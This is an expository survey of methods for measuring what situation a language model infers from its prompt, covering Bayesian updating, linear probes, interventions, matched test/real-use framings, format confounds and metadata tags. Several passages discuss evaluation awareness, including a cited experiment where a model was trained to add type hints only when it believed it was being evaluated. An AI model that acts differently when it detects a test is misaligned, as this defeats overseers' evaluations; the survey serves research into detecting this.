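# Measuring which situation a language model has inferred from its prompt

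## What it means for a model to infer a situation

A large language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. The right probabilities depend on where the text came from. After the sentence "Every bank in Iceland has been shut for a month", a wire report will probably continue with a statement from the central bank, a novel with someone standing in a queue, and a reading test with a list of questions. To predict well, a model therefore has to track, in some form, what kind of source the text comes from.

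A model's *inferred situation* is the circumstances that its outputs or internal computations treat as having produced the prompt. These include the kind of text, its source and date, whether the events it describes are real or invented, and whether the prompt comes from a test or a real user. "Infer" here means that the model's predictions shift with the evidence in the text. Researchers want to measure the inferred situation because behaviour can depend on it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a function takes) to its code only during evaluations. After this training, the model added type hints when the prompt stated or implied that it was being evaluated.

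### From text predictor to assistant

In pre-training, the first stage of building a model, developers adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across a huge collection of books, news articles, code and forum threads. The result is a *base model*. Given a question, a base model may answer it or continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

Marks and colleagues explain that a base model can already serve as a rough assistant. The developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and lets the model write the Assistant's next turn. This format makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the model. This is *conditioning*, which means fixing part of the text, usually with a prompt, so that the model predicts what follows given that part. Developers then post-train the model by running it on many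 such dialogues and reinforcing the replies they prefer. This changes the model itself and produces a *chat model*. Marks and colleagues think post-training mostly refines the Assistant, a character the model continues to simulate, but they are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour this explains.

### The world and the camera

Most methods for measuring inferred situations are based on an idea from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023). The paper borrows a thought experiment about a program that predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. If a thief takes the diamond and props a screen in front of the lens, the footage may look the same as it would with the diamond in place. To predict footage well, the program needs hidden variables for the world (where the diamond is, whether there is a thief) and for the camera, since things out of view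 can later affect what the camera records. Given some frames, the program infers the hidden states that probably produced them, then uses those states to predict the next frame.

A language model's "camera" is the process that collects its training text. People write about some of what happens, some of that writing reaches the internet, and developers scrape, filter and cut up a portion of it. For the Icelandic sentence, the hidden variables include whether the banks shut, who wrote the sentence, for whom, when, and how the page ended up in the collection. The date has to be estimated because web pages, unlike video frames, do not arrive in order. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as a way to think about a model, in the form of a Bayesian network (a diagram of variables and the dependencies between them), and do not claim to have found such a network inside one.

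Every measurement is affected by the fact that a prompt is only an *observation conditional*, which fixes what text is seen but not what is true in the world. A user can't directly set whether the banks are shut. They can only supply a sentence saying so, and the model's predictions will then reflect whichever states of the world tend to produce such a sentence. Adding "this is a true story" doesn't settle the matter, because novelists write that sentence too. Even a web address at the top of the page could be faked or mislabelled, a limit that also applies to the proposal by Hubinger and colleagues to tag training text with its date and address.

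In their own demonstration, they gave OpenAI's text-davinci-003 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend). The model wrote that no single solution exists. When they put "ARC Technical Report" before the heading, using the name of an alignment research group, the model wrote a report that announced a full solution and then offered generalities. The longer heading had changed what kind of document was likely, but they could not tell from the output whether the text was the model's best attempt at the problem.

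### The Icelandic banks in odds

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update that a piece of text should cause. For two candidate situations A and B:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

P(A | text) / P(B | text) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(text | A) / P(text | B)]

The prior odds are how common one situation is relative to the other, regardless of the text. The likelihood ratio is how probable the text is under the first situation relative to the second.

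A newspaper-style report that every bank in Iceland has been shut for a month might be real news, alternative-history fiction, satire, or a passage written to test a model. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Situation | Share of newspaper-style text | Chance that such a text reports the closure | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real report | 97% | 1 in 10,000,000 | 31% |
| Alternative-history fiction | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 32% |
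| Satire | 1.5% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% |
| Test of a model | 0.5% | 1 in 50,000 | 32% |

The odds of a real report against fiction start at 97 to 1. The closure is a hundred times likelier in fiction, so the odds become almost even. If the next line is "Answer the questions below", and that line is a thousand times likelier after a test passage than after a real report, the odds of a test against a report go from about even to about a thousand to one. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so researchers usually work with *log-probability*, the logarithm of the probability a model gives to a piece of text. The difference between a text's log-probabilities under two situations measures how strongly the text favours one over the other.

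The probability of each next word is the average of its probabilities under the four situations, weighted by the posteriors in the last column. The priors also depend on what the model has learned. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a prompt in which Evan Hubinger leaves the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might assign a high probability to his leaving to be near family. If it has learned that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might assign a higher probability to his leaving because of an earthquake.

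### What the model answers, what it encodes, what it acts on

Suppose someone gives a model the Icelandic report and wants to know which situation the model has inferred. "Inferred" could mean any of three things.

The situation a model has inferred could be the one it names when someone asks. Asking is easy and works even when researchers can't access the model's internals. But the question adds text to the prompt, which changes the evidence the model infers from, and a chat model's reply also reflects its training in how an assistant should reply.

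Inferring a situation could mean encoding it in the model's activations. A model processes text in layers, and at each layer and word it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an *activation*. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads one property from activations using a weighted sum. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) built a probe for factual truth. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and ran the model on each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They recorded the activation at the answer word in every layer and fitted a logistic regression to separate factual answers from false ones, keeping a tenth of the questions back as a check. The fitted weights define a direction, and an activation's position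 along that direction is the probe's reading. A good score means that the activations contain the information in a form a simple classifier can pick up, though the rest of the model may not use it.

The inferred situation could also mean the one that drives the model's next words, and identifying it requires an intervention. Psychologists have long used the term "situation model" for the unstated picture of events that a reader builds. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding*, Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues (2023) looked for something comparable in models that fill in masked words. They used pairs of sentences such as "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful" and "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't available", where the last word decides whom "he" refers to. They replaced the activation at a chosen layer and word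 with the one from the partner sentence and measured how far the odds between Paul and George moved. Swapping the deciding word's activation in the early layers switched the prediction, while swapping between the synonyms "available" and "accessible" had no significant effect. The same method would work on the Icelandic report: take activations from a copy that carries a satirical magazine's name, put them into the plain copy, and see whether the continuation turns to jokes.

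The three can disagree. A direction in a model's activations can predict its judgment of genre well and still be a poor means of changing it. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, rate how well various emotions and genres fitted short stories after each sentence. Probes on activations from the story alone, without the rating question, predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so answers and activations agreed. But when the researchers pushed the activations along a probe's direction at a single layer, the later layers cancelled the change. They had to push across seven layers to move the ratings. A direction computed as the difference between average activations for contrasting texts worked at one layer.

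### Do models update like this?

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct check of the odds formula. It measures prior, likelihood and posterior in separate runs on base models of up to about 15 billion parameters. In one example, the model must infer a speaker's favourite novelist from a remark that hints at the choice. The paper then compares the shift in log odds that the hint warranted with the shift that occurred. The correlation between the two rose with model size, from 0.48 in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.74 in the largest Qwen 2.5 model. Every model moved too little. The listed slopes lie between 0.30 and 0.48, where a perfect updater would score 1. At a slope of 0.48, a clue that should multiply the odds by 100 multiplies them by about 9. Why this happens is unclear. On the Icelandic report, such a model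 would stay closer to its prior, which favours a real report, than the table suggests.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave language models sequences of biased coin flips. The models updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and most of their error came from poor priors (starting estimates).

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the idea into a formula that predicts behaviour. They filled Llama's prompt with up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as, say, a narcissist would, and treated "this persona" against "any other" as the hidden variable. They also steered the model, which means adding a fixed vector to its activations. Their formula is

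log odds of the persona = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior, m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and a, γ and α are fitted constants. The exponent makes each additional example count slightly less. On held-out data, predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.98. The formula also explains why behaviour can change suddenly. Evidence accumulates in the log odds with little visible effect until the total nears zero, and then the answers flip. The formula handles only two hypotheses, the models are small, and it fits averages over many prompts better than single responses.

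*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides supporting evidence from inside the model. The team fed six open models long strings of letters from hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that move between unseen states and emit letters. One can calculate the exact posterior over a machine's unseen states from its letters. Linear probes recovered this posterior from the activations, accounting for 83 to 99% of its variance at the best layer, even though 30 of the 40 machines were newly designed and so probably absent from the training data. When the team replaced the relevant part of the activation with an unrelated posterior, predictions became much worse. However, the models' predictions were less accurate than the posterior in their activations would allow. The main model's were typically only about as accurate as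 those of a predictor that looks at the last three to five letters.

### The case against a single inferred world

Someone who accepts much of this may still doubt that a model reading about Icelandic banks has any internal variable for whether the banks are shut. Hubinger and colleagues list "a loose collection of heuristics" among the things a language model might be. On that view, a dateline prompts journalistic prose and an absurd detail prompts satire, but nothing connects the cues. Hubinger and colleagues reply that any such account must allow for mechanisms known to exist in these models, such as circuits that find and continue earlier patterns in a text. That requirement rules out only the crudest versions. Their behavioural evidence was also mixed. When asked whether newspaper excerpts with changed dates were authentic, an older model reacted to some cues and missed obvious ones.

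Tests of stated probabilities give more support to the sceptical view. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked models for the chances of related future events and checked whether the answers obeyed basic rules, such as that the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to one. When each question had its own chat, most combinations of model and rule failed in over half of the scenarios. When the questions shared one chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 10% and Gemma 4 31B in one case out of thirty. Models also failed to work out posteriors in a simulated laboratory without a written chain of reasoning, even though they had been given all the probabilities. With reasoning switched on, the error fell almost to zero. That is encouraging for people who want AI systems to weigh evidence, but it is weaker evidence about the unwritten updating that shapes each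 next word, since a model can do Bayesian arithmetic in its written reasoning without doing it as it reads the prompt.

A model's own output can also move its probabilities. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view. A consistent Bayesian's probabilities should not drift on average in this procedure, but the model's drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. This is a problem for inferring the situation from generated text, because a continuation that happens to open with a joke can raise the model's probability of satire.

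The remaining objection is that a model may not have inferred a single situation. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions who never picks an object and only keeps each answer consistent with the ones before. Each answer shrinks the set of possible objects, but the set never has to contain just one. By this account, a model holds a set of possible roles in the same way. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) turns the game into a test. It instructs the model to choose a target secretly and keep it, and looks for cases where the model drifts to another target even though its answers never contradict one another. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) similarly found that when a prompt mixes examples of several tasks, the model gives probability to several of them at once.

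A model that follows Bayes' rule can spread its probability over several situations. In the table above it has to, since no candidate gets more than a third of the probability. A measurement that returns one label for the Icelandic report would be wrong about such a model even if it picked the top candidate. Sampling a single continuation has the same defect, since it yields either a news story or a chapter of a novel. Only many samples, or the probabilities themselves, will show how evenly the model was split.

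## Setting up a test with known answers

A researcher who wants to know how a model divides its probability among situations has to list those situations before choosing a method, because any method can only select from the listed answers. For the Icelandic report, the list could be the four situations in the earlier table plus "none of these".

The situations on the list have to be mutually exclusive. "News" and "news from 2009" can't both be on it, because one text can be both. A less obvious overlap is between "real report" and "test", since a reading test may reprint a real newspaper article. One solution is to define "test" as a passage written for testing. Another is to ask separately whether the events are real and why the model was given the text, with a list of answers for each question.

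The "None of these" option matters because the model may have inferred a situation nobody listed, such as a translation exercise. Without that option, the probability goes to the closest listed situation. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models understand their own circumstances, asks which stage of a model's existence a text comes from, with options that include testing, pre-training and deployment (real use). Fixed options are easy to score, but the model's choice doesn't show how well any of them fit.

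### What to vary

A good test changes one part of the situation, such as the source, and keeps the date and everything else the same. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (2026), a study of the open model Gemma 4, always paired an authoritative heading with its own body text. Together they shifted the model's preference by 1.054 nats (natural-log units), which multiplies the odds by about 2.9. The design can't show how much of the shift came from the heading. One more condition, with the same heading over neutral text, would have shown this.

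The remedy is to vary the parts independently. For Iceland, a researcher could write a sober version of the report and an absurd one, then present each version once under a newspaper's name and once under a satirical magazine's name. Comparing the four prompts separates the effect of the name from the effect of the text.

### Nobody can look up what the model inferred

Suppose a method returns "test" for a prompt that came from a user. Either the model misjudged the prompt or the method misread what the model inferred. Nobody can check directly which error occurred, because we can only find out what the model inferred by using some method.

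*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes how this problem undermines tests of lie detectors. To label a statement as a lie, a researcher has to know what the model believed. In one scenario from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent, and the US President asks it about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked it who would most likely send such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher.

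A different system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and Smith and colleagues found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise, whereas "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always ended the MASK roles. They think the Qwen prompt changed what the model believed about itself. If the model were merely obeying the prompt, telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen should have had the same effect, but it did not. A model can therefore treat one prompt that begins "You are" as a role and another as a fact, so a researcher can't take the prompt's wording as the right answer.

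One partial solution is to start with easy cases. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare the task to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, which starts with simple topics, such as whether there are chairs in the room, before harder ones, such as monetary policy. They recommend test questions that have settled answers and that the model should get right. If a method then gives a wrong reading, the error is more likely in the method than in the model.

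The drawback of easy cases is that many other things coincide with the right answer. Herrmann and Levinstein re-tested a probe for truth that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Easy cases are also weak evidence of how well a method works on ambiguous prompts, where people most want a reading.

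### Building the prompts

The simplest material is documents of known origin, such as real newspaper reports, published satire and old test passages. A researcher removes the mastheads, addresses and dates, then checks whether the method recovers the source. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) used this approach to see whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 transcripts of models taking tests and 333 of models working for real users, and added a question to each asking which kind it was. They scored the answers by AUROC, which here is the chance that a random test transcript is rated more likely to be a test than a random real-use transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89.

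Transcripts of known origin can still contain side clues that affect scores. In a separate comparison of six models, Li and colleagues found that which model had written the real-use transcripts accounted for 11.25% of the variance in scores. All six models rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with the model under test didn't remove the effect, so they advise taking real-use transcripts from that model's family.

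Matched pairs control for side clues by keeping the task text the same and changing the framing. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, crossed six ways of announcing a test with six ways of suggesting ordinary use, and wrapped byte-for-byte identical tasks in all 36 combinations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs with lines such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". The reverse is also useful. If the line "Reading test, item 14" stays and a weather forecast replaces the Icelandic report, a measure of whether the model has inferred a test or real use should barely change.

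Matched pairs have their own weakness, because a framing such as "this is a true story" is only a claim. People with a real question seldom say that it is real, so a model could reasonably treat the statement as a sign of a test. Documents of known origin don't have this problem, which is a good reason to use both methods.

### Four questions about a method

A reliable method is one that earns a yes to each of these:

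1. Is the reading the same on repeats and rewordings?
2. Does it move when the situation changes, and stay put when only the layout changes?
3. Does it carry over to new prompts?
4. Does it predict behaviour?

Repeats are easy to run, but methods tend to fail when prompts are reworded. Noël found that the scores of evaluation-awareness probes depend heavily on the wording of the prompts used to build them, and estimates that ranking models takes about nine pairs of framings, whereas researchers usually use one.

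Testing whether a method carries over requires prompts that were not used to build it, preferably of a different kind. Li and colleagues used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20, then checked the choice on held-out transcripts. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another.

### The Icelandic report, scored by hand

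In this example, which uses invented prompts and scores, a method scores each prompt from 0 to 1, where higher means "test". A researcher takes the Icelandic report, adds a question about when the banks will reopen, and puts both in four pairs of framings.

| Pair | Test framing | Real-use framing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Reading test, item 14." | "My sister lives in Reykjavik and sent me this." |
| 2 | "Benchmark of news comprehension." | "I fly to Keflavik on Friday with one bank card." |
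| 3 | "A grader will mark your answer." | "We import cod and our supplier has gone quiet." |
| 4 | "Sample question for evaluating a model." | "I'm putting together our morning news email." |

Out of habit, the researcher formats the test prompts as numbered items with four lettered answers and leaves the real-use prompts as plain prose. The first two columns below show the scores for these prompts, and the last two show the scores after the researcher swaps the layouts.

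| Pair | Test, numbered | Real use, plain | Real use, numbered | Test, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.19 |

The AUROC is the fraction of test and real-use pairs in which the test has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Four tests and four real uses make 16 pairs. In the first two columns, the test scores 0.91, 0.84 and 0.77 are each higher than all four real-use scores, which accounts for 12 pairs. The remaining test score, 0.58, is higher than three real-use scores and lower than the fourth, 0.62. The test score is therefore higher in 15 of the 16 pairs, an AUROC of 0.94.

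The third column is the layout-only control, which asks the same question about the traveller with one bank card but presents it as a numbered item. Test prompts score higher than these prompts in only 10 of 16 comparisons, or 0.63. When both sides are in plain prose, the test prompts score higher in 8 of 16, which is chance. When numbered real-use prompts are compared with plain ones, the numbered ones score higher in 15 of 16. The method therefore separates two layouts of the same request exactly as well as it had seemed to separate tests from real use. This is a *format confound*, meaning that the measurement depends on a prompt's layout and not on the situation.

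Layout is also evidence about the situation. Travellers rarely write multiple-choice questions, so a model that follows Bayes' rule should assign a higher probability to a test when the prompt is multiple-choice. A score that rises with the numbered layout could therefore accurately reflect a change in what the model has inferred. The last column does count against the method, because prompts openly labelled as tests score no higher than requests from real people.

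Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, ran this kind of crossed design on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A linear probe trained on benchmark questions against user chats of similar length misclassified 94.5% of real-use prompts in benchmark layout as tests, and detected none of the conversational test prompts. A second probe, trained on all four combinations of purpose and layout, reduced the false alarms to 7.2% and detected every conversational test. However, all the conversational tests came from one dataset, which also supplied training examples, so the second probe may partly be detecting that dataset.

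### What a score of 0.9 means

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every number in the table would leave the first result at 0.94, although no test would then score above 0.5. *Calibration* further requires that the scores work as probabilities, so that about 80% of the prompts scoring 0.8 are tests.

Calibration also depends on how common tests are. When half the texts in a set are tests, a calibrated score of 0.9 means the evidence favours a test by 9 to 1. If only one newspaper-style text in 200 is a test, as in the earlier invented figures for Iceland, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 199, or a probability of about 4%. A threshold chosen on a balanced set will therefore raise far too many false alarms on ordinary traffic.

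Real prompts rarely come with a correct probability to compare against, but the puzzles in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) do. In one, a hidden function turns each number from 0 to 15 into a number in the same range. The function is equally likely to be a shift, which adds the same amount to every number and wraps round after 15, or an arbitrary one-to-one pairing. The first example fits both. The second is certain to fit the same shift if the function is a shift, but has only a 1 in 15 chance of fitting it if the function is an arbitrary pairing. If it does fit, the correct probability of a shift rises to 15/16, or 94%. A third matching example raises it above 99%.

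On a related puzzle, where applying the function twice returns the original number, the probabilities implied by older chat models moved in the right direction but were badly calibrated. GPT-4o's probabilities were off by 0.18 on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 0.50, compared with 0.004 for a tiny model trained on the puzzle. Part of the gap is measurement error, because the researchers had to estimate the chat models' probabilities from 20 samples or from the five most likely answers.

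### Checking that the classifier isn't doing the work

A probe is a trained classifier, so it may learn the task without the model's help. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same probe on a *control task* with random labels. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which a probe can only memorise. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. They call this 26-point difference the probe's *selectivity*. A more flexible probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

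Later papers dispute what the control measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control always gives a word like "love" the same random tag, although it can be a noun or a verb in real text, so the control rewards pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy drops sharply on a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe.

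Jin and Rinard (2024) suggest a more demanding control in *Latent Causal Probing*. They trained a small model on programs that steer a robot around a grid. The training texts showed where the robot started and finished but not the steps in between, which the researchers could compute. They then compared a probe for those hidden steps with a probe for the steps the robot would have taken under altered rules. If a probe computed the steps itself instead of reading them from the model, it should predict the steps under the altered rules just as well.

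Training on shuffled labels detects memorising but not format confounds. Noël trained a classifier only on word counts from a widely used set of test and real-use prompts, with no language model involved. Its AUROC was 0.993 with the true labels and 0.515, near chance, with shuffled labels. The shuffled-label result didn't reveal that words such as "choices" were enough to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. Anyone testing a probe on the Icelandic prompts should run both a shuffled-label control and a word-count classifier.

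### Agreement between methods, and with behaviour

Psychologists faced the same problem with personality tests, since they can't observe honesty directly either. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out two requirements. Different methods of measuring the same trait should agree (*convergent validity*), and measures of different traits should not agree too closely, even when they share a method (*discriminant validity*). Campbell and Fiske call every test a "trait-method unit" because its score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it.

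In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, while their ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings probably captured a general impression of each child more than either trait.

Applying this to a language model requires measuring at least two properties with at least two methods. The properties could be whether the prompt comes from a test or real use and whether its content is real or invented, and the methods could be asking the model and probing its activations. The probe for "test" should agree with the model's answers about tests more than it agrees with the probe for "invented". If the two probes agree most with each other, they are probably both detecting some other feature of the prompts, such as layout.

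Heidari and colleagues found only weak convergence between two measures of whether a model recognizes a test. In six open models, a probe separated test prompts from real use with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, but its scores hardly correlated with whether the models' output mentioned being tested (the coefficient was below 0.19 at every layer). The low correlation is less of a problem than it looks, because all the prompts in that comparison came from a test and at least 93.9% of the responses showed no sign of awareness, which left little variation for the probe to match.

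Behaviour is the hardest check to arrange, because the researcher needs something the model does differently in the two situations. Hua and colleagues created such a difference by training a model to add type hints only during evaluations. For the Icelandic pairs, the difference could be in practical advice. A model that takes the traveller to be real will probably mention carrying cash, and a good score should predict when it does. Intervening on the model's activations gives stronger evidence than predicting its behaviour. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations in the probe's "test" direction, models' mentions of being tested rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so the direction affected the output even though the probe's readings had not predicted it.

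## Reading the date, address and source the model predicts

*Metadata* is information about a document, such as a newspaper report's date, title and place of publication. If a model has learned to predict metadata along with text, a researcher can give it the Icelandic report and read off the date and web address it predicts. The researcher can also work in the other direction and compute the probability the model assigns to the report given each source on a list.

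### Opening a tag after the text

Hubinger and colleagues describe the forward version in a footnote and credit it to Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds. During pre-training, the developer inserts tags at random points in the text. Each tag contains the document's web address and date, in random order, between an opening and a closing marker. The model learns to predict the contents of a tag as it does any other text. To find out what source the model has inferred for a prompt, a researcher appends the opening marker and looks at the probabilities of what comes next.

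For the Icelandic report, one could let the model fill in the tag 500 times and count how many of the addresses belong to newspapers, fiction sites and satirical magazines. Scoring a fixed list of addresses takes fewer runs but misses any site not on the list.

Random placement lets the researcher open a tag after the first sentence, and in another run after the fifth, and compare the estimates. It also keeps the tag from acting as a clue to the source, since every kind of document contains tags. The random order matters because the model conditions on whatever it has already filled in. If the address always came first, the predicted date would depend on the address the model had just guessed.

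This was a proposal, not an experiment. The closest recent models are in *Beyond URLs*, where Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on educational web pages. In some runs they put a tag after the text, containing a web address, a quality score, or a topic and format, and trained the model to predict it. They wanted to speed up training, and models that predicted detailed topics and formats needed 80 billion tokens (words or word fragments) to match what ordinary training reached with 100 billion. But the prediction error they reported excludes the tags, so it doesn't measure how often the predicted tags were right.

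Beelen and van Strien (2022), in *Metadata Might Make Language Models Better*, measured this on a much smaller scale. They further trained DistilBERT, a small model that fills in masked words, on nineteenth-century British newspapers with the year of publication in front of each passage. To test it, they hid the year and took the model's top guess. On 10,000 unseen passages of 100 tokens, the guess was wrong by 8.2 years on average, compared with 13.9 for always guessing the most common year. Hiding the year in 75% of the training passages, which gave the model more practice at predicting it, cut the error to 6.1. When they deleted all the years mentioned in the passages, the error of 8.2 rose only to 8.6, so the model mostly wasn't copying dates from the text.

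The year also affected the model's predictions for other words. The model filled the gap in "due ___ Majesty's" with "her" when the text was preceded by 1860 and with "his" when it was preceded by 1810. The newspaper's politics were harder to predict, and the model scored 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing got about 0.2. Beelen and van Strien suspected that this was because most passages had no partisan content, but the model did no better on passages containing words such as "Tory".

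Where the tag goes in training makes a large difference. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave each of 100,000 synthetic documents an identifying tag. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to answer questions about the documents and then name the one that supported its answer. When the tag appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model did poorly on documents it had not practised answering questions about. When the tag followed every sentence, the model's first choice was right 47.3% of the time. They suggest that a tag at the end becomes linked to the whole document, while a question concerns one fact in it. Prompts are often fragments too, so this favours tags at many points over a single tag at the end. Repeating the tag made the training text about 80% longer.

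Developers usually pack several documents into one training sequence, and the model was linking identifiers to neighbouring documents, so the researchers also had to stop it from attending across document boundaries. Anyone training on tags would face the same problem. However, the experiment is about where a model learned a fact, not what source it infers for a new prompt.

### Comparing the text under each label

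The backward method works on models that have only ever seen labels in front of text. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on passages that each began with a code for their source, such as Wikipedia, Books or the name of a Reddit forum. The model therefore learned p(x|c), the probability of a text x given a code c. Bayes' rule turns this round:

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) p(c)

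The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The researcher calculates the right-hand side for every code and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the 200-token Icelandic report has a log-probability of −410 after a news label and −405 after a fiction label. The difference is 5, so the report is e⁵, or about 148, times as likely under the fiction label. If the researcher assumes news is 20 times as common as fiction, the posterior odds of fiction are 148 to 20, or about 7 to 1, which is a probability of 88%.

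A gap of 5 over 200 tokens is 0.025 per token, so the average token is only about 2.5% more likely under the fiction label. A bias of 0.01 per token would move the gap to 3 or 7. The table gives the resulting probability of fiction for three priors, the last of which comes from the first Icelandic table.

| Prior odds for news over fiction | Gap of 3 | Gap of 5 | Gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
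| 20 to 1 | 50% | 88% | 98% |
| 97 to 1 | 17% | 60% | 92% |

Biases of this size are easy to introduce. If the news articles in training nearly always began with a dateline, a report without one will lose probability under the news label in its first few words. A single word can also account for the whole gap. If the report names an invented bank, and that name is 148 times as likely after the fiction label as after the news label, the other 199 tokens contributed nothing overall. Listing the difference token by token will show this, and rewording the labels will show how much of the gap depends on their wording.

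CTRL's predictions of a text's source can change when a single punctuation mark is removed. When Keskar and colleagues used it to rank the most likely sources of "Global warming is a lie.", the top three were the Reddit forums r/unpopularopinion, r/conspiracy and r/science. Without the full stop, r/eli5, a forum for simple explanations, came first and r/conspiracy dropped out of the top three.

The experimenter chooses the prior, and it can matter as much as the text. Keskar and colleagues first used each source's share of the training data, found that this favoured the large sources too heavily, and gave every source the same prior instead. A uniform prior is reasonable for asking which source a text most resembles, but it is wrong for finding out what a model infers when it reads the text with no label, because the model then uses the prior it has learned. The forward method includes that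 learned prior automatically. If a model can predict labels as well as condition on them, a researcher can compare the two methods. They should agree if the model follows Bayes' rule, but Imran and colleagues found that models update too little on new evidence, which is a reason to expect a gap.

The backward method has no "none of these" option, but scoring the report without a label helps check whether the list of sources is complete. If it is, the unlabelled probability is an average of the labelled ones, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. If the report scores −405 and −410 with the two labels but −398 without one, either the right source is missing or the labels themselves make the text less likely.

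### MeCo and MAPLE

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put the site's address in front of each web page for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with this method, called MeCo, matched an ordinary model trained on 50% more text.

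Gao and colleagues trained the MeCo models to predict each page's text but not its address, after early trials in which training on the address slightly hurt performance. These models therefore can't be read forward. They do respond to an address in front of a prompt, as the backward method requires. On common-sense questions, one scored 60.9% after the address of a trivia site and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Training with random strings instead of addresses worked just as well, so the benefit seems to come from grouping pages by source rather than from the addresses themselves.

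In *MAPLE*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on English-language news, with the web address, country and continent before each article. They tested the models on 1,700 questions whose answer depends on the country, such as which agency releases census numbers. They asked each question twice, with tags for two different countries, and counted a switch when the model's scores moved towards the right answer for both.

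The 3-billion-parameter model switched on 24.1% of the pairs. A model trained on the same articles without tags, but given the tags at test time, switched on 21.4%. Most of the effect therefore came from reading the tags as ordinary text.

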